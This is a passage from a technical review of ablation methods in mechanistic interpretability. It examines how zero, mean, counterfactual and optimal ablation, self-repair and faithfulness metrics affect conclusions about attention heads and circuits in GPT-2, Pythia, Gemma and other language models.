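| Random sets | 0.029 |
| Sets matched by layer | 0.051 |

None of the 2,000 control sets had as large an effect as the selected heads. Matching the control sets to the selected heads by layer nearly doubled the average control effect, probably because three of the five selected heads are in the first layer, where any damage affects all later layers. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the prompts (correlation 0.974).

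The evidence that these heads matter specifically for copying is weaker. The paper subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying and got 0.139, but about 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large. In a second run with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of the random sets matched it. Some of the damage may therefore be general disruption. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads passed this test.

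All these results come from corrected code, because the original code zeroed part of the layer's mixed output instead of a single head. Across the 144 heads, the original and corrected effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two sets of five most important heads did not overlap. The corrected code includes tests confirming that the ablation changes only the intended head and that removing the ablation restores the original output.

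Similar checks exist for counterfactual ablation. Replacing a head's output with its own clean value should change nothing, and replacing every component's output and the input embeddings with counterfactual values should reproduce the counterfactual run exactly. If a method fails such a check, comparing it with other methods means little.

The paper uses only zero ablation and acknowledges that zeros may put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Its controls show that the selected heads have larger effects than comparable heads, but not whether those effects come from lost information or from zeros misleading the later layers.

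### What graded metrics show and hide

Replacing accuracy with a graded metric removes the threshold problem, but one still has to look at each answer separately. The next table shows five possible outcomes on a single four-option question. The logit difference is between the right answer and the counterfactual one, and the KL divergence is from the intact run.

| Outcome | Right answer | Counterfactual answer | Other two options | Logit difference | KL divergence |
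|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 85% | 5% | 5%, 5% | 2.83 | 0 |
| Information lost | 25% | 25% | 25%, 25% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Misled | 5% | 85% | 5%, 5% | −2.83 | 2.27 |
| Drawn to another wrong option | 5% | 5% | 85%, 5% | 0 | 2.27 |
| General damage | 1% | 1% | 1%, 1% | 0 | 4.02 |

In the last row, the remaining 96% of the probability goes to words that aren't options. The logit difference identifies the misled model but is 0 for three different failures. KL divergence separates those three but is the same for a model that follows the counterfactual answer and one that is drawn to another option. The probabilities of the individual answers distinguish all five.

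Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the same contribution can have a large or negligible effect on an answer's probability, depending on what the other components do. Adding 2 to the logit of one of two answers raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to 99.9%. Log-probability is less distorted at the low end, but it also levels off once the model is nearly sure, and it doesn't show which wrong answer gained when the right one lost. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics for each experiment, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and they treat agreement between metrics as stronger evidence than any single score.

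They warn in particular that the logit difference can make general damage look like recovery. This happens in denoising, which starts from a run where the model strongly favours the wrong answer. Suppose "John" leads "Mary" by 3 on the clean prompt and trails by 3 on the swapped one. A patch that scrambles the model, so that it no longer prefers either name, raises the difference from −3 to 0. On a scale from the swapped run to the clean run, that counts as 50% recovery, although the patch restored nothing. The logits or log-probabilities of the two names would reveal the problem by showing that the wrong name lost support without the right one gaining any.

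The same distortion can affect the comparison between ablation methods, because a more destructive replacement can produce a smaller drop. If a counterfactual value has pushed the logit difference down to −3, any further disruption that flattens the model's preferences will bring it back towards 0. Accuracy that is below chance can rise in the same way. In the four-option example, a fully misled model scores 4%, while one too damaged to follow the false evidence might score 25%.

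A large change in the logit difference may also leave the answer unchanged. In off-by-one addition, the logit of the ordinary sum was 7.17 higher than that of the sum plus one on ordinary prompts and 1.26 lower on altered ones. When Ye and colleagues ablated the heads outside their proposed circuit, the ordinary sum's logit was 0.56 higher on the altered prompts. The circuit therefore recovered 78.4% of the change from 7.17 to −1.26, but the ordinary sum, which was the wrong answer for the task, still had the higher logit on average.

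## What does an accuracy drop under each intervention show about a component?

What an accuracy drop shows depends on the replacement value, even when the ablation changes only the intended component and does more damage than matched controls. Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation each compare the intact model with a different altered model, so their drops measure different effects. Ablating the same component can therefore cause a large drop under one method and none under another.

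| Ablation | Question the drop answers | A large drop suggests | No drop suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | How does the rest of the trained network do when this output is absent? | The network relies on something in the output, possibly only a constant offset | The network can do the task without the output, perhaps because other components compensate |
| Mean | How much does the output's variation between prompts matter? | The variation helps the model | The average works as well as the real values on these prompts |
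| Counterfactual | How much does the answer depend on the particular fact this output carries? | Changing that fact here is enough to change many answers | The output doesn't carry the altered fact, or other components outweigh it |

Zero ablation comes closest to switching a component off, but the other components learned their weights with this one present. A large drop therefore doesn't show that the task requires such a component, since a network trained without it might have learned to do the task another way. The drop also doesn't show what the component contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that activations carry several facts at once, such as the language of the prompt and the landmark it names, and that an ablation does damage if any of them matters. Zero ablation also removes any constant offset, which carries no information about the prompt. If accuracy doesn't drop, the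 component can be deleted for this task, as long as everything else stays in place. But it may still have contributed in the intact model, with other components compensating once it was removed.

Mean ablation keeps a component's average output and removes only the variation between prompts. A large drop in accuracy shows that this variation helps the model, provided the average isn't itself misleading. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may still need the average, so pruning the component safely would require keeping that average as a constant vector. Mean ablation also can't detect a signal that all the averaged prompts share, such as the presence of a repeated name in IOI prompts.

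A large drop under counterfactual ablation with a rival answer shows that the component's output differs between the two prompts and that later layers act on the difference. This result is more specific than a drop under zero or mean ablation, because the experimenter chose which fact to change, but it doesn't show that the model needs the component. If accuracy doesn't drop, a margin that shrinks without changing sign suggests that the component carries the altered fact but the rest of the network outweighs it. An unchanged margin suggests that the component doesn't carry the fact or that later components fully compensate. In either case, the component may still matter for properties that both prompts share.

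### Unnecessary, yet able to overturn the answer

Three invented components show how the results can differ between interventions. The table gives the average margin in each run. The accuracy in brackets follows from that average if margins are normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 1.

| Component | Clean | Zero | Mean | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but redundant | 8 (100.0%) | 3 (99.9%) | 3 (99.9%) | −2 (2.3%) |
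| Constant | 2 (97.7%) | −1 (15.9%) | 2 (97.7%) | 2 (97.7%) |
| Marks the type of task | 2 (97.7%) | −1 (15.9%) | −1 (15.9%) | 2 (97.7%) |

The redundant component follows the linear model of the margin. It contributes 5 to the margin, and the rest of the network contributes 3. The 3 alone is enough for the model to answer nearly every prompt correctly, so zero and mean ablation, which remove the 5, lower accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Counterfactual ablation replaces the 5 with −5, which brings the margin to −2 and makes almost every answer wrong.

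The other two components act through a later one, which adds 3 to the right answer's logit whenever it receives a signal above 3. Everything else contributes −1 on average. The constant component sends a signal of 4 on every prompt. Zero ablation removes this signal, but mean and counterfactual ablation change nothing because the component's average and counterfactual value are both 4.

The task marker sends a signal of 4 on prompts from this task and 0 on all others. Its average over an equal mix of prompts is 2, which is too weak to trigger the later component, so mean ablation does as much damage as zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation leaves the signal at 4 because the counterfactual prompt comes from the same task. If the experimenter had averaged only over prompts from this task, the average would also have been 4, and mean ablation would have done no damage.

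Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising, which includes counterfactual ablation, as a test of whether the replaced values were necessary to maintain the model's behaviour. That description is too strong for the redundant component. The model does almost as well with zeros or the average in place of the component's clean value, so it doesn't need that value. It only needs the component not to supply the opposite one. If accuracy drops sharply under counterfactual ablation and hardly at all under mean ablation, the component can make a correct answer wrong but probably isn't necessary for a correct answer. The neurons that Han and colleagues ablated in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct came close to this pattern on physical reasoning, where accuracy fell only slightly under mean ablation but much further under counterfactual ablation.

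### Zero and mean ablation of a head in Gemma-2-2B

In a 2026 post, a hobbyist described a head in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B that seemed important under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. The hobbyist had trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12, to represent each internal vector as a combination of a few active features from a large set. One of the roughly 16,000 features responded when a word or phrase appeared for the second time within a short stretch of text.

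To find out which head drives the feature, the author ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 sequences that each contained a repetition. The table shows how the feature's activation changed for four of the heads.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 appeared to drive the feature, and the author began to write it up as a one-head circuit. The author then tried mean ablation, which made the feature slightly more active.

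The two results are compatible. They suggest that the feature depends on head 3's usual output but not on how that output varies between sequences, much like the constant component in the previous table. The author attributes the difference between the results to the zeros, which did not occur in training.

Alternatively, mean ablation may have missed a real contribution. The average came from the same sequences, which all contained a repetition, so if head 3 signals that a word has recurred, its average may preserve part of that signal. How much it preserves depends on whether the average covers every position or only the repeated word. Using an average over sequences without repetitions would test this explanation. Wang and colleagues used a similar average, taken over prompts without a repeated name.

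The case is a useful warning but weak evidence about ablation in general. It covers one layer of one model, its effect sizes come from a single run, and it includes neither resample nor counterfactual ablation. It also measures a feature's activation rather than the model's accuracy. Even in this layer, the methods sometimes agreed. Ablating head 6 with either method lowered the activation of a different feature, related to repeated phrasing, by about 30%.

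### Why *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation

*Thinking Sparks!* studies attention heads that become active when a language model receives further training in step-by-step reasoning. To test whether these heads matter, it set groups of about 5 to 10 heads to zero and ran the model on mathematics and science tests. The paper gives three reasons for choosing zero over mean ablation:

- It asked what happens to test scores when a group of heads is completely off, rather than what information each head carries.
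- Open-ended reasoning prompts vary widely in length, meaning and stage of reasoning, which makes it hard to find a suitable set of prompts to average over.
- In a pilot with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mean ablation hardly distinguished between groups. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), ablating five reasoning heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did ablating five heads from the base model's circuit.

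The third reason is the least convincing. If two groups matter equally, a good method should produce equal accuracy drops, so the pilot doesn't show that mean ablation failed. The same model's scores under zero ablation don't clearly favour the reasoning heads either. AIME is another mathematics competition, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
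|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Heads from the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The reasoning heads mattered more than the base model's heads on the two AIME tests, but less on GPQA and AMC. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the reasoning heads' effect on AIME 2024 amounts to one problem. Ablating the trivia heads brought every score to zero, so the network can't function with them switched off. Reasoning may depend on the trivia they help to recall, or zero ablation may have removed an offset that later layers need for any task. Mean ablation of the same heads would help to tell these explanations apart.

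In the 7-billion-parameter version, ablating any of the three groups of heads (reasoning, base-model or trivia) raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to between 50.0 and 53.3. These gains amount to only three or four problems, and the model samples its answers at random, so noise is at least as plausible an explanation as all three groups impairing the model on that test.

The paper also ablated heads in Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer with or without explicit reasoning. With reasoning off, the model used many additional heads, which the paper interprets as compensation for the missing reasoning steps. Setting a group of these heads to zero raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6, but halving their output lowered it to 20.0. If the heads did harm in proportion to their output, halving it should also have raised the score, though by less. With up to 64 attempts at each problem, the intact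 model was slightly more likely than the ablated one to solve it at least once, so whether the heads look harmful or helpful depends partly on how many attempts are allowed.

*Thinking Sparks!* acknowledges that mean or counterfactual ablation is often preferable when researchers control the prompts tightly. It treats a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal", not as a faithful estimate of their contribution to the computation. That limit is reasonable, but even then the model may need the heads for an offset rather than for reasoning.

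### Backup components

The redundant component in the earlier example is unnecessary because the rest of the network already gives enough support. In real models, a component can also seem unnecessary because other components change their behaviour once it is removed. Wang and colleagues found this in the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small. When they disabled the name mover heads, other heads that normally contribute little began to copy the right name. They called these heads backup name movers.

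*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the effect for three name movers and eight documented backups. In the intact model, the right name's logit was 2.57 above the other name's. Removing all three name movers lowered this margin only to 2.29, a loss of 11%, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their normal outputs, so they couldn't react to the removal, lowered the margin by another 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

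Ablating one group at a time therefore undervalues both. A small model from the same paper shows how extreme this can become. Let q be 1 if the main component is working and 0 if it isn't, and let b be the same for the backup. Their joint contribution to the answer is

q + (1 − q) × b

With a main component and a backup, the result is 1 if either or both work and 0 if neither does. Each component appears useless when ablated alone, although the answer needs one of them. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to a logical OR gate.

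Backups are hard to find by ablating heads one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures each head's effect with the name movers intact and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. The paper scores each ranking by how often it places a documented backup above another head, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking by growth scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ranking by single ablations in the intact model.

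As a control, the paper removed other sets of three heads instead of the name movers, choosing sets whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth in the network. The growth ranking then scored only about 0.40. The backups therefore seem to respond to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

The evidence is weaker outside this task. In 12 tests covering several types of head, growth correlated positively with the amount of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

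### Self-repair in ordinary text

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found it in 2023 when they ablated whole attention and MLP layers on factual prompts, and named it the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. The remaining 30% would usually be enough to identify an important component, but the ablation gap would greatly understate its contribution.

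Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They then compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to that logit without passing through later components:

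self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

For example, if ablation removes a head's direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of these models, though the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components more than made up for the loss, so the model did better without the head. The average gap can therefore be close to zero even when there are large effects in both directions.

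They also noted, from informal observation, that self-repair didn't seem to affect induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by predicting "B" after "A B … A". *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) later reported strong compensation for such heads in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. It applied mean ablation to each model's five strongest induction heads, to the other heads in a larger group that includes them, and to the whole group.

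In four other models, ablating the five heads alone did have an effect, and the effects of ablating the two parts separately added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole group. This is the reverse of the backup pattern, in which ablating both parts together does more damage than the sum of the separate ablations. It suggests that the two parts depend on each other, so removing either one disables much of the same behaviour.

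### Heads that suppress a favoured answer

Later components can also compensate for an ablation by doing less than before. A copy suppression head, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2023, lowers the logit of a word in the prompt that earlier components already predict. On the Mary and John prompt, the name movers raise the logit of "John" and the suppression head lowers it, so ablating the suppression head raises the margin. Ablating a name mover weakens the prediction of "John", so the suppression head lowers its logit less, which offsets part of the loss.

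Suppose a name mover adds 2 to the margin, and a suppressing head responds by subtracting 1.4. If an ablation removes the name mover's output, the suppression disappears too, and the margin falls by 0.6 instead of 2. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and argue that it is unclear which number is the component's true effect. The 2 measures what the name mover writes, while an ablation gap can only measure how much worse the model does without it, which here is 0.6.

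Rushing and Nanda found that individual MLP neurons also compensate for ablated components. When they ablated a late attention head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined, even though its layer has 11,008 neurons. But the neurons that compensate change from prompt to prompt, so researchers can't remove this kind of self-repair by freezing a fixed list of neurons. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

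Some self-repair comes not from any head or neuron but from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the vector's length. Ablation changes the factor to S′. For a head in the last attention layer of a model where no later component reads its output, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

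Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half the expected 0.5 drop. If the ratio is 1.04, the change is 0.60 − 0.52 = +0.08, so removing a helpful head raises the right token's logit.

Rushing and Nanda observed such increases under zero ablation in Pythia-160M. They estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. Since the final rescaling can't change which answer ranks first, it can distort comparisons of logits much more than comparisons of accuracy.

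### Does the model compensate for a wrong value as it does for a missing one?

Self-repair could affect the comparison between ablation methods if later components compensate for a missing signal but not for a wrong one. No published experiment appears to test this by removing the signal from a set of heads, then replacing it with a wrong one, and comparing how the backups respond. Rushing and Nanda compared zero, mean and resample ablation of one late head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The normalisation factor shrank, amplifying the remaining logits, on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. This kind of self-repair therefore depends on the replacement value, but the experiment did not include a replacement chosen to support a rival answer.

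The proposed mechanisms lead to different predictions. The table uses a hypothetical name mover head that adds 2 to the margin. In the last two rows, later components make up for 1.4 of this when the head stops contributing.

| How later components respond | Margin lost if silent | Margin lost with the opposite value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| In proportion to the signal | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
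| Only to a missing signal | 0.6 | 4 | 6.7 |

Copy suppression should respond in proportion to the signal. If the name mover starts to favour "Mary", a suppressing head can push "Mary" down just as it did "John". Both ablations then do less damage, but the ratio between them stays at 2.

Ahmad and colleagues found that many later units opposed the core neurons' signal roughly in proportion to its strength, which provides some support for this prediction. But their finding concerns units that suppress a signal, not backup heads that take over a task.

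Backup heads might instead respond only when the task appears unfinished. Rushing and Nanda discuss the speculative iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers can perform the same task and each improves on the current prediction. Under this hypothesis, the earliest head able to perform the task does so and also writes a signal that the task is complete, which keeps later heads inactive. If an ablation removes this signal, a later head performs the task. The output from a swapped prompt would contain the wrong name but probably the same completion signal, so the backups would stay inactive, leaving less to counteract the wrong name.

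Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence for the hypothesis. Backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and they begin to do so on the indirect object task if they receive the input that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 medium, one head's direct effect weakened when they added the head's own output to its input, and it weakened further as they added more. These results suggest that heads can respond to work already done, but they don't show whether the response depends on which answer the earlier head promoted.

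Wang and colleagues' results are also inconclusive. They used mean ablation to find the backups, which should preserve any completion signal common to the averaged prompts. If such a signal keeps the backups inactive, the backups shouldn't have responded. But the averaged prompts had three different names and no right answer, so the name movers may not have produced the signal there.

An experiment on GPT-2 small could separate the two predictions by giving the three name movers their values from a prompt with the names swapped, then measuring the eight backups' contribution to the original margin. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the name movers raised that contribution by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. If the backups respond in proportion to the signal, the swap should raise their contribution by about twice as much, to roughly 2.8. If they respond only to a missing signal, their contribution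 should stay near 0.57. In that case, part of the extra damage from counterfactual ablation would come from the lack of self-repair, and the accuracy drop under zero or mean ablation would understate how much the name movers normally contribute.

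## Does the choice of ablation change the verdict on a whole circuit?

To test a proposed circuit, researchers leave it intact, ablate everything else in the model, and measure the share of the model's performance that remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues calculated this share by dividing the average margin between the two names after ablation by the intact model's average margin. Their IOI circuit scored 87% with mean ablation over ABC prompts.

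A circuit can consist of whole components or of edges, the connections through which one component receives another's output. Overwriting a component changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting an edge changes the input to only one. Li and Janson count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so testing a circuit of 1,000 edges means overwriting the other 31,491 at once. With counterfactual ablation, the replacement values can all support the same wrong answer.

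### Many small contributions

Suppose that, in the linear model of the margin, a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small adds 3 to the margin and each of the other 130 components adds 0.03. Together, the 130 add 3.9, so the clean margin is 6.9. Ablating any one of the 130 lowers the margin by 0.03 with mean ablation, or by 0.06 with a value that supports the rival answer. Both are less than 1% of the margin, so none of the 130 looks important alone. The table shows the effect of ablating all 130 together.

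| Values outside the circuit | Added by the 130 components | Margin | Share of clean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.9 | 6.9 | 100% |
| Averages | 0 | 3.0 | 43% |
| All from one prompt with the rival answer | −3.9 | −0.9 | −13% |
| Each from its own random prompt | About 0 | About 3.0 | About 43% |

The circuit gives the right answer when the other 130 components are set to their average values, but the wrong one when they are set to their values from a rival prompt. It fails in the second case because it has to outweigh their combined push toward the rival answer, which it can do only if it contributed more than they did in the intact model.

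The last row shows that ablation is risky when the replacement values favor the same answer. If each component takes its value from a separate random prompt, about half of the values favor each answer, and they nearly cancel. Their sum is typically only about 0.03 × √130, or 0.3, from zero. If all the values come from one prompt, the sum grows in proportion to the number of components rather than its square root.

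### The sports-player circuit

A circuit that Nanda and colleagues described in 2023 shows this effect in a trained language model, Pythia 2.8B. The model reads "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" and then completes a second sentence, such as "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of". The answer is always football, baseball or basketball, and the model is right if it gives the correct sport the highest logit of the three.

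Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested this circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). With mean ablation outside the circuit, the model could still tell the sports apart. When they instead took the outside values from a prompt about a player of a different sport, such as the baseball player Babe Ruth, accuracy fell to 0%. They call this resample ablation, but it is counterfactual ablation in the sense used here because they always chose a player with a different answer.

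They also ablated the whole model, including the circuit. Accuracy was about 33% with averages, as expected from guessing among three sports, and 0% with values from the other player. The circuit therefore scored no better than no circuit in the counterfactual test. It may still have contributed, because accuracy would also be 0% if the circuit supported the right sport on every prompt, but always more weakly than the rest of the model supported the wrong one.

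Miller and colleagues do not think their result refutes the original claim. Nanda and colleagues were trying to find where the model recalls the fact, not every component needed to produce the answer. Part of the network can look up a player's sport, and the model can still answer incorrectly when the rest of the network contains information about someone else. When Miller and colleagues ablated the circuit itself, performance collapsed with both kinds of replacement, which supports the claim about where the recall happens.

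### From below 0% to above 100% on one circuit

Miller and colleagues took their replacement values for the IOI circuit from ABC prompts, which introduced no rival answer, but the circuit's faithfulness score still varied. When they ablated components, values from single ABC prompts gave lower faithfulness than averages over 100 such prompts. The difference was not statistically significant when they ablated edges.

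Other choices mattered at least as much. Ablating edges instead of components raised the score substantially. When the ablation also spared the token positions that belong to the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the intact model did. Ablating every position lowered the score. Across these combinations, some scores were below 0%. Miller and colleagues think such results would have made the circuit's discoverers much less confident in it, and might have led them to include different edges.

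Even mean ablation gave different scores depending on how many prompts were averaged. Wang and colleagues used about seven for each sentence template, and faithfulness rose steadily as more were used. An average over a few prompts probably keeps traces of the names in those prompts, so it acts partly like a value from a single prompt. With more prompts, these traces cancel out, and the average comes closer to removing information without adding any.

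The score also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose the clean margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and both margins are 2 after the ablation. Dividing the average ablated margin by the average clean margin gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating the ratio for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gave substantially higher scores for their circuit. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, as can happen when the clean margin is close to zero. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit and the model behave quite differently on many prompts.

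A third circuit, in a four-layer model without MLP layers, fills in the names of a function's arguments in Python documentation. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside it, this circuit also performed much better with mean ablation than with values from prompts with different argument names.

### When zero ablation demands the larger circuit

Counterfactual ablation isn't always the stricter test. Miller and colleagues also examined tiny transformers whose weights a program had compiled from a known algorithm, so it was clear how they worked. One of them takes a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x".

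In this model, the only useful information one edge carries is each token's position in the string. The positions are the same in every string, so replacing the edge's value with its value on another string changes nothing that the model uses. Zero ablation removes the positions and breaks the computation. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation.

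In an earlier study, Conmy and colleagues (2023) graded three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms used values from other prompts. None of the three fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit that counterfactual ablation implies, and adapted two of the algorithms to ablate edges instead of whole components. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

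The choice of ablation therefore helps to define the task. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for an IOI circuit that should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that only has to choose the right name. In the second case, the mean has to be taken over prompts that call for a name, because a mean over general text would also remove much of the information that a name should come next.

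### The best 1,000 edges under each method

Miller and colleagues mostly held the circuit fixed and varied how they tested it. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit under each ablation method and compared the losses. On IOI, with circuits of 1,000 edges (about 3% of GPT-2 small), the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The table gives these differences as multiples.

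| Ablation outside the circuit | Loss as a multiple of the loss under optimal ablation |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual | 1.5 |
| Mean | 2.6 |
| Resample | 8.3 |

The order matches the one for single components on IOI. In the sports task, though, counterfactual ablation did far more damage than mean ablation, probably because the sports prompts always supplied a rival answer and the IOI prompts usually did not. For counterfactual ablation to be the harsher method, its replacement values have to push the output in a damaging direction, however many of them there are.

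On Greater-Than, circuits again had by far the lowest loss under optimal ablation, out of the four methods. Li and Janson conclude that small parts of the model explain its behaviour on both tasks much better than earlier tests suggested.

They also compared the circuits researchers had identified by hand with the best ones their search found. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the manual circuit's on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other three methods, circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones had losses 84% to 85% lower on IOI and 70% to 84% lower on Greater-Than.

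Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits rest on a thorough understanding of the model and so probably contain the important components. If so, their high losses under the older methods come largely from spoofing by the ablated components. The argument is plausible but partly circular, because it relies on the manual circuits containing everything important, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to check.

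A search can also reduce spoofing without finding more of the mechanism. Suppose an edge contributes little on clean prompts, but its replacement value would give a later component misleading information. Adding the edge to the circuit keeps that value out and lowers the loss, so the search may include it. The resulting circuit contains both edges that perform the task and edges that are there only because overwriting them does harm, and we can't tell them apart from the loss alone.

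Optimal ablation has a related weakness. Its constants can carry information that all prompts in the task share, such as that a name should come next, even though they carry none specific to any one prompt. A low loss then shows that the circuit can choose the name, but not necessarily that it can work out that a name is needed. The older methods can preserve such information too, but only optimal ablation adjusts the constants to make the best use of it.

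The number of edges a task seems to need depends on the search algorithm as well as the ablation method. With counterfactual ablation on IOI, Li and Janson's search found a circuit of 385 edges with a loss of 0.220. The smallest circuit with a comparable loss from ACDC, an earlier algorithm that considers edges one by one, had about twice as many edges.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

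A common benchmark could settle some of these choices by convention. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark). Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

The benchmark compares counterfactual, mean and optimal ablation only as ways of finding circuits. It tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation, so it can't show how the same circuit would score under another method. Its measure of faithfulness also differs from that of Wang and colleagues:

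faithfulness = (circuit's margin − fully ablated model's margin) / (intact model's margin − fully ablated model's margin)

In the earlier example with 130 outside components, mean ablation gives a score of (3 − 0) / (6.9 − 0), or 43%. With values from a rival prompt, the fully ablated model has a margin of −6.9, so the score is (−0.9 + 6.9) / (6.9 + 6.9), also 43%. In the linear model, the formula corrects for the direction of the replacement values and measures the circuit's share of the total contribution. But it gives the same score to a model that answers correctly, with a margin of 3, and one that answers wrongly, with a margin of −0.9.

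Mueller and colleagues computed this score for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Their distance measure is the average gap between the score and 1, so 0 is best. Circuits made of random edges have a distance of about 0.75. The calculation gives this value if circuits recover nothing with up to half of the edges and everything with all of them.

The next table gives the distances for the three cases where they used all three ablation methods. They chose the edges by attribution patching, the same gradient-based estimate Han and colleagues used to choose neurons.

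| Task and model | Found with mean | Found with optimal | Found with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

For the other eight combinations of task and model, they compared only mean and counterfactual ablation, and counterfactual ablation gave the smaller distance every time. On a second, private set of test prompts, mean ablation gave the smaller distance in two cases, but only by 0.01.

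Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do best, because it was used both to find and to test those circuits. The result is therefore poor evidence that it finds the components that matter most. Their version of optimal ablation was also weaker than Li and Janson's. To save computation, they trained each constant with the rest of the model intact, instead of training the constants together with the circuit.

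One of their tests did not depend on how they ablated the rest of the model. They trained a small transformer to solve IOI with a circuit they had specified, then checked how often each method ranked an edge from that circuit above an edge outside it. Mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual ablation 0.73, where chance is 0.5. These differences are small and come from one artificial model, but they don't suggest that counterfactual ablation's large advantage in the main results comes from better circuits. A more precise gradient method that also used counterfactual values scored highest, at 0.81, so how precisely a method estimates an edge's importance may matter more than the replacement value.

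The benchmark's replacement prompts also differ in whether they point to another answer. Mueller and colleagues describe the ablation as pushing the model towards the opposite answer. That fits multiple-choice questions with reordered options, since the right letter changes. But for IOI, the circuit track uses ABC prompts, which have no right answer. Its IOI scores therefore mainly measure whether a circuit can work without the information outside it, while the multiple-choice scores may also measure whether it can withstand false evidence.

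The distance also depends little on very small circuits. It weights all sizes equally, so circuits with less than 5% of the edges make up only 5% of the range. Li and Janson's circuits of 1,000 edges fall within that 5%. The benchmark's results and theirs therefore concern different questions, even where both are about IOI in GPT-2 small.

A second measure averages the faithfulness score itself, so higher is better and values can exceed 1. The best circuits for IOI in Gemma-2 2B reached 3.20. They probably left out components that work against the right answer, which makes them better at the task than the whole model but worse as a description of it. The distance measure penalises this kind of circuit, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that it also penalises a search that correctly identifies strong opposing components,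 because including them in a circuit lowers faithfulness and so increases the distance.

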